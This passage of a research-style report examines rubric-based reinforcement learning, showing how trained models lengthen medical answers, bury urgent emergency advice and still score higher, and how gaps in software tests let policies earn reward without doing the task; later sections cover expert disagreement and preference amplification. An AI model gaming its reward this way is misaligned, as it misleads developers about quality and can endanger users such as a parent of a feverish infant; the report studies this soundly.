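*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger drop in medicine. Training lengthened the average medical answer of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, from 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The model's score on the criteria that HealthBench's physicians had written for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria for critical behaviour fell by more than half. Both sets come from physicians, and a developer who looked only at the conversation-specific criteria would have reported an improvement.

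Two judges also compared the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The last column shows how much the score changed on four general criteria, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unnecessary material.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model | Change on general criteria |
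|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

Training improved the writing answers on every measure in the table. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only slightly, even though the trained model's answers contained more unnecessary material. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek judged the extra content to be worth the length while GPT-5.6-luna did not.

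Medicine may have suffered most because its rubrics often give credit for merely mentioning something. Naming a relevant item in a medical answer, without analysing it, gained 32% as much reward as adding substantial material that nobody had asked for. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and naming an item had no detectable effect on the reward in writing or science. The researchers do not know why writing improved. The rubrics also had about 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 in the other domains, so the study can't separate the effect of the domain from that of the rubric's design.

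### How a long answer buries urgent advice

Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so the baby needs urgent medical care. Answer A says this in two sentences. Answer B is 9,000 characters long and mentions emergency care near the end. Answer C is the same as B but leaves out the emergency advice.

| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
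|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek emergency care now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains common causes of fever | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives advice on feeding | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Warns against giving medicine without asking a doctor | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Uses clear headings | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 30 | 33% | 100% | 67% |

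Answer C scores twice as much as A even though it omits the emergency advice, the only advice that matters. Giving zero to any answer that omits this advice would eliminate C's score, but B would still score three times as much as A. To favour A over B, the rubric also has to require that the emergency advice come first.

Real answers show the same fault. In one case from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the answer runs for 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911. In another, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria for the case. One criterion requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

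### Adjusting scores for length

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) acknowledges that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that developers can use length to raise scores without making answers more useful. OpenAI therefore adjusts its scores for length on HealthBench and on HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark of how clinicians use chatbots. On HealthBench Professional, the formula is

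adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

GPT-5.5 Instant had a raw score of 40.7, and its answers averaged 2,775 characters. The length adjustment subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above a baseline of 2,000 and adds points for answers below it. GPT-5.5 Instant therefore lost 2.3 points, which reduced its score to 38.4. The older GPT-5.3 Instant scored 33.8 with an average of 2,285 characters and lost 0.8 points. The adjustment narrowed the newer model's lead from 6.9 points to 5.5.

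OpenAI set the penalty by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity and measuring how the score changed with length. The penalty therefore estimates how many points extra length usually earns, not how much a long answer inconveniences a clinician or endangers a patient. It is 2.99 points per 500 characters on HealthBench, 3.92 on its hard subset and only 0.20 on the consensus criteria, where writing more does little to raise the score.

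The length adjustment is too weak to correct the ranking in the example of the feverish baby. If answer A has 200 characters, it gains 5.3 points under the HealthBench Professional formula and scores 38.6. Answer B loses 20.6 points and still scores 79.4. At the rate for the hard subset, A would win by 47.4 to 45.1.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* used a similar method and warns that its adjusted scores do not remove the influence of length. Asking a model for a detailed answer changes the content as well as the length, and the researchers estimated the effect on two models but applied that estimate to ten. Unadjusted scores remain common. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER trained partly on rubrics. The model had the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench's hard subset among those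 compared. At OpenAI's rate of adjustment, an extra 1,000 characters per answer would lower a model's score on that subset by nearly 8 points, so adjusting for length could change the ranking.

Developers can also optimise for a length-adjusted score. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system whose developers knew the HealthBench Professional formula and instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the length penalty by 4.7 points. The developers chose the range by looking at scores, though clinicians may well prefer the shorter answers.

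### Better graders and earlier stopping

In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger grader reduced false credit and limited the loss of overall quality. The trained medical policy's rating fell by 0.95 points on the 7-point scale with the stronger grader, compared with 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, the rating fell by 0.31 points instead of 1.65. Cost limits the use of stronger graders, since a training run needs a huge number of grades. Yang and colleagues put the price of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times that of GPT-4o mini, so they used Sonnet only for periodic checks.

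Periodic checks can still show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They gave the policy the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely the policy was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises while the policy is learning what good answers contain. With the weaker grader, the likelihood levelled off or fell partway through training, while the reward kept climbing. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

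### Hiding criteria during training

A policy can exploit a criterion such as "is well organised" by starting every answer with the same tidy summary. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the reward for such tricks by hiding a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, late in training.

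| Model size and subject | All criteria | 30% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains in medicine are too small to trust, because nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the medical run in which half the criteria were hidden, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than when it trained on all the criteria. Hiding 60% of the medical criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing.

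Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest model trained on all criteria peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the average score late in training for runs with hidden criteria. A developer who stopped training at the peak would therefore gain more than one who hid criteria and kept training.

Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria together, and report gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over hiding them separately. The largest gain, in medical runs with the 4-billion-parameter model, depends on which runs are compared, because hiding similar criteria together did 1.1 points worse in an earlier pair.

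### Changing how criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares ProRubric, which gives points only for complete groups of criteria, with several other changes to the medical training.

| Training reward | Consensus criteria | Detailed criteria | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
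| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, with a criterion on directness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric, with a criterion on directness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

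Cutting answer length by 42% barely helped, so length is more a symptom than the cause. The KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the starting model, protected the consensus score mainly by preventing the policy from learning much. Giving critical criteria more weight didn't help either, which is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on large penalties. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), for example, one invented citation costs 6 points, more than the 5 points for getting both the direction and the size of a medical effect right. That scoring may be sensible for comparing finished systems, but *EvidenceAgentBench* did not test it as a reward.

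The table also helps settle a disagreement about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave things out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to adding up points. When the grader gave one overall mark based on the same criteria, the consensus score recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost. Keeping the weighted sum but adding a criterion that the answer should be direct, stay in scope and suit the user recovered 8.2. Making both changes recovered 18.1 points, bringing the score to 44.1. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, though the new criterion's effect looks larger than it is because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check.

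Training the model to imitate answers that had each scored best out of six on a rubric is a simpler method, and it did better on the consensus criteria than any of these rewards. The resulting model scored 66.3 on those criteria, well above the untrained model, and about the same as ProRubric on the detailed criteria. But imitation lowered performance elsewhere, including a drop of 5.7 points on a medical exam where ProRubric's score barely fell.

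### Held-out criteria and fresh review

The researchers could detect the damage because they had kept the consensus criteria out of training. In a repeat of the medical experiment, the consensus score fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps, so an early check would have shown most of the decline. But held-out criteria need protection, because the held-out score becomes another target once developers choose models or write new criteria to improve it.

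Fixed criteria also miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. A physician who writes a rubric before training has no reason to mention emergency advice that starts 2,000 characters into an answer, because no model is doing that yet. One remedy is to update the rubric during training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* does this in the last stage of rubric training, where a language model compares the policy's current answers with reference answers and writes new rubrics. These can cover new behaviour, but they don't add any new expert judgement.

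OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a continuing review in which more than 260 physicians have assessed over 700,000 model answers. Their comments become rubrics and other criteria for measuring new models. In a separate test, physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a different panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. This suggests that a developer can use physicians' criteria extensively without producing answers that physicians dislike. But OpenAI did not compare models developed with and without fresh review, so other changes could explain the result.

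### Whether human experts would agree

In all three studies of rubric hacking, language models judged whether the trained models' answers were worse. Some evidence suggests that such judges agree with experts. Those used by Mahmoud and colleagues had macro F1 scores of about 0.79 to 0.81 against medical and science experts. But the experts had assessed whether older models' answers met individual criteria, and had not compared whole answers. Humans have therefore not directly checked the finding that the judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% of questions.

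In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians on the consensus criteria almost as often as physicians agreed with each other, with scores of 0.62 and 0.65. The gap was wider on criteria about the complexity of answers, at 0.45 against 0.57, which is a concern because the study is about overlong answers. The consensus score fell by 28 points with DeepSeek as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with a model from the same family as the training grader. Since the score fell with all three judges, the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

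Some evidence suggests that physicians would also dislike the long answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians' own answers averaged 94 words, while typical model answers had 200 to 500. Szymanski and colleagues likewise found that dietitians and psychologists often preferred a shorter answer than GPT-4 did. Physicians could test this by comparing answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

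Experts didn't write the training rubrics either. All three studies relied mainly on RubricHub, a collection of rubrics generated by language models, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also used model-written rubrics for science. Gunjal and colleagues trained on physicians' rubrics, but they also tested the model with rubrics of that kind, which could hide this sort of damage. Physicians' rubrics put more weight on faults to avoid, about 22% in HealthBench compared with under 9% in RubricHub, so they may be harder to exploit. The trained models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but in medicine, with the weaker grader, false credit grew about as fast in the 32-billion model as in the 7-billion one.

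### Objective tests are open to hacking too

A program that runs software tests rarely passes code that fails them, so it avoids most of the grader errors that Mahmoud and colleagues counted. But tests can have gaps, just as rubrics can. If the tests for a sorting function use only three lists, a policy can earn the full reward by storing the three sorted lists and returning the right one, without learning to sort. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro and found tests that an incomplete solution could pass. Training on such tests would reward incomplete solutions. The summaries from the model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, show the same problem.

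Models can also overfit when trained too long on checkable answers. Yu and colleagues stopped training early both with rubric rewards and with rewards based only on checkable answers, and found that late overfitting was worse with the latter. Using programs to check individual criteria also reduced false credit. Yu and colleagues hide the question's image from the model grader, which might otherwise infer the right answer from the image and credit a response that never states it.

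Gaps in software tests are often easier to find than gaps in a rubric. Running the sorting function on a fourth list would expose the trick in seconds, and any developer who repeated the test would get the same result. A reader has to know which advice is urgent to recognise that a 9,000-character medical answer is worse than a short one.

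## When one group's taste becomes the standard

Experts who agree that a letter is accurate may still disagree about its style, and training can turn a modest majority preference into almost uniform output. Suppose lawyers compare blunt letters (style A) with conciliatory ones (style B) and pick the blunt letter 60% of the time. A reward model based on the Bradley–Terry formula then gives style A a higher reward by

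ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

The policy is trained to maximize this reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model writes both styles equally often, the best policy writes each with a probability proportional to exp(reward / β).

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of letters in style A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
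| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, in general, training raises each side's share of the votes to the power 1/β. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a style that 80% of raters prefer makes up 99.9999% of the output. These results hold for a policy trained to its optimum, so a run that stops earlier will amplify the majority less.

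The starting model also matters. If the lawyers split evenly, the two styles earn equal rewards, so a model that wrote conciliatory letters only 1% of the time before training still writes them 1% of the time afterward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme form of this "preference collapse" and reports it in experiments with the language models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

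Whether the amplification does harm depends on why 40% of the votes went to style B. If those votes were mistakes, the model should ignore them, as a majority vote would. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used preference dataset, and that much of this is probably random error. But if the 40% came from lawyers whose clients need a conciliatory letter, the model has stopped producing letters that those clients could use.

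### What pooling hides

In one group of 100 lawyers, 60 might always prefer blunt letters and 40 always prefer conciliatory ones. In another, all 100 might be nearly indifferent, each picking the blunt letter 60% of the time. Once a developer pools the votes and drops the raters' names, the two groups look the same and produce the same reward. A model that writes only blunt letters disappoints 40 lawyers every time in the first group and hardly troubles anyone in the second. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that a single reward cannot serve groups with conflicting preferences and shows how such a reward can follow the majority while ignoring the minority.

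Whether judges prefer an AI's answer to a doctor's can depend on their seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues, 2025), AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, answered 100 written cases. For each case, three eye doctors (a consultant, a fellow and a resident) compared AMIE's answer with a human doctor's, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%.

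The pooled figure of 53% looks like a near tie, but the grades disagreed sharply. If we count every other vote as a preference for the human answer and apply the formula with β at 0.1, a model trained on the residents' votes would write AMIE's kind of answer 99.9% of the time, and one trained on the consultants' votes would do so 0.3% of the time. There were only three doctors in each grade, so the gap may reflect those nine people more than their seniority. A developer who hires a panel of nine faces the same uncertainty.

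### Shared standards and taste in design

Developers could handle disagreement more easily if they knew which qualities were matters of taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026) proposes that professionals agree about checkable qualities, such as readable text, and disagree about matters of taste, such as the mood of an image. Its 28 evaluators came from 13 countries and worked in five domains: advertising images, brand images, product videos, desktop applications and landing pages. In each domain, they judged work at three stages: ideation, which explores possible directions; mockup, which develops one of them; and refinement, which makes small corrections before delivery.

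Four AI models produced a design for each of 93 prompts. The evaluators compared the designs in pairs, rated each from 1 to 5 on adherence to the prompt, usability and visual appeal, and explained their choices. Hopkins and colleagues report 5,940 comparisons, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written responses.

They measure agreement with Kendall's W. To calculate it, add up the ranks that each design receives, and let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. For m evaluators and n designs,

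W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if everyone ranks the designs in the same order and 0 if all the rank totals are equal. With five evaluators and four designs, W equals S/125. For example, rank totals of 8, 11, 14 and 17 give an S of 45 and a W of 0.36. W averages 0.2 when five people rank at random, so 0.3 means very little agreement.

| | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
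| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

The advertising images fit the proposal. As agreement rose, the share of comments about typography grew from 3% to about 34%, so evaluators were paying more attention to something they could check. For landing pages, Hopkins and colleagues think agreement fell because every model's page had become acceptable, which left evaluators to choose by taste.

Agreement would also fall if the pages had become so similar in quality that evaluators were nearly guessing. Ratings of the four models' landing pages did not differ significantly at the mockup or refinement stage. Asking the same evaluators to judge the pages again a month later would help distinguish between the two explanations.

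The reliability figures are low too. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It is below 0.1 for 22 of the 60 combinations of model, domain and stage, including 10 of the 12 for landing pages, and only one of the 60 exceeds 0.6. Each alpha covers a single model's designs, which may have been too alike for evaluators to tell apart reliably. The alphas also don't separate the three qualities, so they can't be used to confirm that evaluators agreed more about following the prompt than about visual appeal. At the refinement stage, ratings of usability and visual appeal correlated at 0.82, which suggests that evaluators barely distinguished them.

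Only about five people judged each domain. All the authors work at Contra, the company whose freelancer network supplied the evaluators, and Contra could benefit if developers bought more judgements of this kind. The distinction between shared standards and taste is sensible, but the benchmark gives only weak evidence of where to draw it.

### Designers agree about as much as film audiences

*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) collected separate rankings for nine criteria, which shows more clearly how they differ. Two groups of five designers ranked images from four AI models, with 80 prompts per criterion. One group judged aesthetic qualities, and the other judged how well the image matched the brief. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew samples of the same size from older datasets in which people had ranked sushi, rated films or compared photo-style images. The table converts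 their results into the share of pairs that two people put in the same order, which would be 50% by chance.

| What people ranked | Same order |
|---|---|
| Photo-style images, for quality | 65% |
| Designs, for correct text | 61% |
| Films | 61% |
| Designs, for the layout requested | 59% |
| Sushi | 57% |
| Designs, for the colours requested | 57% |
| Designs, for mood and tone | 57% |
| Designs, for visual hierarchy | 56% |
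| Designs, for the craft of the typography | 56% |
| Designs, for colour harmony | 55% |

The checkable criteria mostly come out slightly higher, as Hopkins and colleagues would expect, but designers often disagreed even about whether the text was correct. The two groups also saw different prompts, so some of the gap may come from the people or the images. The two studies are not fully independent, because two Contra staff members worked on both.

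Zhu and colleagues also looked for factions, groups of designers with consistent but opposing tastes. They counted cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for 21% of prompts, and mixed factions could produce more. The designers produced cycles for 6% to 15%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share one weak order of preference, with individual noise, and recommend training one model on everyone's votes, giving more weight to pairs where designers agree.

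This test can miss a minority, however. If four designers always rank the images in one order and the fifth always reverses it, the majority follows the four and no cycle appears. Average agreement between pairs of designers would then be 60%, close to the figures in the table. Each group did have one designer who disagreed with the rest much more than anyone else did. Five people are too few to tell whether that designer is careless, eccentric or typical of a fifth of the profession.

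Nine existing AI judges agreed with the designers' majority between 50% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small model trained on the new rankings reached 61%. A single designer agrees with the majority 74% of the time, although that majority includes the designer's own vote.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Experts can also agree with each other and still prefer something that the people they serve do not. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the preferences of 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes with those of 516 college-educated general readers. The writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. The writers and the general readers then chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and no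 writer judged their own work.

In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| | Trained writers: style | Trained writers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
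|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of these results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. When general readers judged the quality of fine-tuned text, the odds ratio was 5.42. The AI passage won 70% of those comparisons, so its odds were 70/30, or 2.33, and the human passage's odds were 30/70, or 0.43. Dividing 2.33 by 0.43 gives 5.42.

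When the models were given only instructions, trained writers and general readers disagreed about the text they produced. A developer who trained on general readers' votes would have kept the style that trained writers disliked. Trained writers tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because those passages contained more clichés, and general readers minded this much less. Fine-tuning removed most of these signs of AI writing, and both groups then preferred the AI text. So part of the disagreement was about particular habits of the models, which further training could change.

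General readers' tastes also differ. Their agreement on quality, measured by kappa, was 0.08 when the model had only instructions and 0.12 after it was fine-tuned, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers. A model built to please the average reader may therefore suit few of them especially well. The trained writers' preferences are not fixed either. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed expert writers who had preferred AI passages and found that they had begun to doubt their own sense of what good writing is.

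### Clinicians and patients

In medicine, the difference can affect treatment. Anticoagulants lower the risk of stroke for people with an irregular heartbeat but raise the risk of bleeding. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* found that 152 patients and 164 physicians weighed these risks differently. Patients considered a disabling stroke 2.6 times as important as major bleeding outside the skull and 16 times as important as a less serious bleed. Physicians know far better than patients how likely each event is, but, as in the dispute over the Denver police's bullets, that doesn't settle how much each event should count. A model trained on physicians' favourite treatment plans would learn both their estimates of the risks and their priorities.

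Patients and clinicians can also judge the same conversation differently. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Participants held 866 conversations with either a plain chatbot or one that followed a set of preparation steps. Three clinicians reviewed 272 of the conversations, and participants completed a survey after 460. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the clinicians' ratings and the participants' own.

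Both groups still favoured the structured chatbot. Clinicians rated 67% of its conversations as comprehensive, compared with 51% of the plain chatbot's, and 74% of its users felt prepared, compared with 57% of the plain chatbot's users. Tan and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the two kinds of rating as independent. They tested for a correlation of at least moderate strength, so they could have missed a weaker one, and most ratings were high, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

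Experts can be more lenient judges than the people a system serves. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinical evaluators tended to rate AMIE's consultations more favourably than patients did on the criteria both groups used. Patients were most often neutral about AMIE's honesty and whether it would keep their information confidential.

People can also judge a text differently depending on what they know about it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,455 people for *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*. Respondents rated AI-drafted replies 0.30 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale, but they were less satisfied with the AI replies when they learned that an AI had written them. A developer who uses clients instead of experts as judges therefore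 still has to decide what the clients should know about the text.

### How a panel's taste can mislead

A panel may represent a school or a fashion more than a whole profession. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend their choice of judges by pointing out that 17 of the 20 young writers *The New Yorker* selected in 2010 had a degree from a creative-writing programme. This may be because the programmes attract or produce good writers, or because editors and programme teachers have come to admire the same kind of prose. We can't tell which from the judgements of a panel of graduates.

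Awards can also make one group's taste the standard. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DesignTaste*, wrote 403 briefs based on award-winning designs and gave them to six image models. All six scored lower for originality than the award winners. But one AI judge gave all the scores, and the prizes reflect what particular juries admired. Of the 100 winning posters, 62 came from Switzerland, 30 from Germany and 8 from Austria. The benchmark's code is also hosted in an account named after ArtArk, the model with the highest overall score.

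A profession's interests can influence a rubric even if every expert is sincere. Lawyers might give points to any letter that advises the client to hire a lawyer. That is often good advice, but it also brings lawyers work, and agreement among lawyers would not show how much each reason influenced the criterion. Asking former clients or a free advice service to review it would be a better check than adding more lawyers.

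Amplification can also eliminate a method that most experts don't use but that sometimes works better. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a geometry problem that requires coordinates. If 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the trained model may keep trying constructions and never solve the problem. In professional work, the loss can go unnoticed because if a model stops drafting conciliatory letters, nobody collects new evidence on how well they work.

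### Sameness in AI designs

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar current models' outputs are to one another. Fifteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each designed 160 screens for websites and apps. The prompts came in pairs with the same goal but different products and content. An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how different two designs were, and the researchers checked it against human labels.

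| | AI models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from other models' designs for the same prompt | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Difference between designs for two paired prompts | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Requirements met | 93.4–99.2% | 98.0% |

The models met nearly all the requirements in the briefs, so a developer who checked only those would have found little wrong. GPT-6 Astra used the same distinctive style for almost everything, so its designs differed the most from those of other companies' models and the least from each other.

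The human figures have two limitations. The first row compares human designs with AI designs, so it doesn't show how much designers differ among themselves. The designers also adapted examples from public galleries, one of which belongs to Kombai, the company that made the benchmark. The study also doesn't show that training on preferences caused the sameness. Many researchers blame such training, but Rusia and colleagues also cite work that traces the problem to the way models first learn to predict text.

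### The case for a single standard

Some conventions protect people who cannot judge the work. A client may like a letter that leaves out the filing deadline because it is shorter and less worrying. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), which compares patients' and physicians' views of AI advice on diabetes, notes that an answer can satisfy a patient but alarm a physician who sees what is missing. Patients in the study mostly accepted the physician's authority on such points and said they would follow their doctor if an AI disagreed.

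A single standard can also be useful when the choice is arbitrary. A software project is easier to maintain if everyone formats code the same way, even if another format would have been just as good. The maintainer in the LOG_WARNING case had a stronger reason to reject the patch, because it could have caused faults later.

If every dispute counts as taste, bad work also becomes hard to criticise. A designer can defend unreadable text as a bold choice, and a developer can describe a model's failures as a matter of style. Low agreement doesn't prove that a quality is a matter of taste. HealthBench's physicians, for example, disagreed most when the user had left out information. A better test is whether the choice could harm someone who had no say in it. A wrong deadline could harm a client. A conciliatory tone usually wouldn't, though it might if the other side took it as a sign that the client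 would give in.

### Keeping the spread of votes

One response to amplification is to make the model's output as varied as the votes. The usual KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and also keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which weights these two effects separately, with β for closeness and α for variety. If the starting model writes both styles equally often, the shares of A and B are proportional to 0.6^(1/α) and 0.4^(1/α). An α of 0.1 gives 98% blunt letters, 0.2 gives 88% and 1 restores the original 60%.

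Slocum and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Mistral-7B. For the same gain in variety, the method reduced quality less than the common alternative of raising the temperature, which makes each word choice more random. With ordinary preference training, the model often gave the doctor in its short stories the same name, while the new method varied the names and plots. However, quality fell when α was high, and the best results came from settings well short of matching the votes exactly. Matching the votes would also preserve the raters' mistakes.

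Variety helps clients when they can choose between drafts. Suppose 60% of clients want blunt letters and the model picks a style at random in the same proportions. With one draft each, 52% of clients get the style they prefer, compared with 60% if every letter were blunt. With two independent drafts each, 76% see at least one in the style they want.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer set the mix directly. Training still maximises the reward, but it adds a penalty when the mix of views in the model's answers moves away from a target. At the optimum,

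share of a view ∝ (share under ordinary training)^(1 − w) × (target share)^w

where w, between 0 and 1, grows with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would give 98% blunt letters and the target is 60%, a w of 0.5 gives 90% and a w of 0.9 gives 68%. In two early experiments, the method raised the reward on one question of values while moving the answers on another closer to the target. Somebody still has to choose the target, and a 60–40 split among lawyers may not be the right mix for their clients.

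### Separate models and chosen juries

Developers can instead learn a separate reward for each group of raters. MaxMin-RLHF does this by inferring the groups from how people vote, then trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. Suppose litigators and mediators score three kinds of letter, each out of 10, and litigators make up 60% of the panel.

| Letter | Litigators | Mediators | Weighted average | Lower score |
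|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |
| Conciliatory | 3 | 9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Firm but polite | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

This method favours the firm but polite letter over the blunt one that a pooled reward favours. The litigators lose four points so that the mediators gain four, and the outcome would be the same if mediators were only 5% of the panel. To find the groups, the method also needs enough votes from each person. Modelling each expert individually takes even more data, and Lin and colleagues had only limited success with it.

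Another approach, *jury learning*, lets the user choose the judges. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed it in 2022 for tasks such as identifying abusive comments. A model predicts how each rater would vote, and the user decides what mix of people should sit on the jury. In their field test, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the verdicts.

Among the eye doctors, changing the mix of the jury can reverse the overall preference. A jury with equal numbers of consultants, fellows and residents would favour AMIE's answers 53% of the time, but one with two consultants and a resident would do so 46% of the time on average. The method makes this choice visible, but it works only if the user knows whom to choose. A parent with a feverish baby may not, and could end up with a jury that reassures them when the baby should go to hospital. Predictions will also be least reliable for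 groups with few raters, and these are the groups that pooling tends to ignore.

### Fixed standards with adjustable style

Hopkins and colleagues recommend that models be consistent where professionals agree and adjustable where they don't. For the dismissal letter, a developer would count the deadline and the right tribunal among the shared standards that every letter must meet, and tone among the adjustable qualities. Training would then reward the model for writing in whatever tone the client requested, without favouring one tone overall.

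Some evidence suggests that professionals already judge in roughly this order. In the refinement stage of the Human Creativity Benchmark, designs with the top usability rating finished in the top two of four 84% of the time, compared with 10% for those with the lowest. Evaluators often said visual appeal decided close contests. The sorting is the difficult part, because designers in the TASTE study agreed no more about whether the colours matched the brief than about mood.

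The model must also still be able to change its style. Dierking and colleagues trained three language models toward one side of disputes about values, such as individual freedom against loyalty to the group, and tested whether they could still answer from the other side when asked. The models did this easily before training, but as training continued they increasingly gave the trained answer whatever the instructions, even on topics that the training had not covered. A user who asks for the minority style may therefore not get it, even if the developer only meant to set a default.

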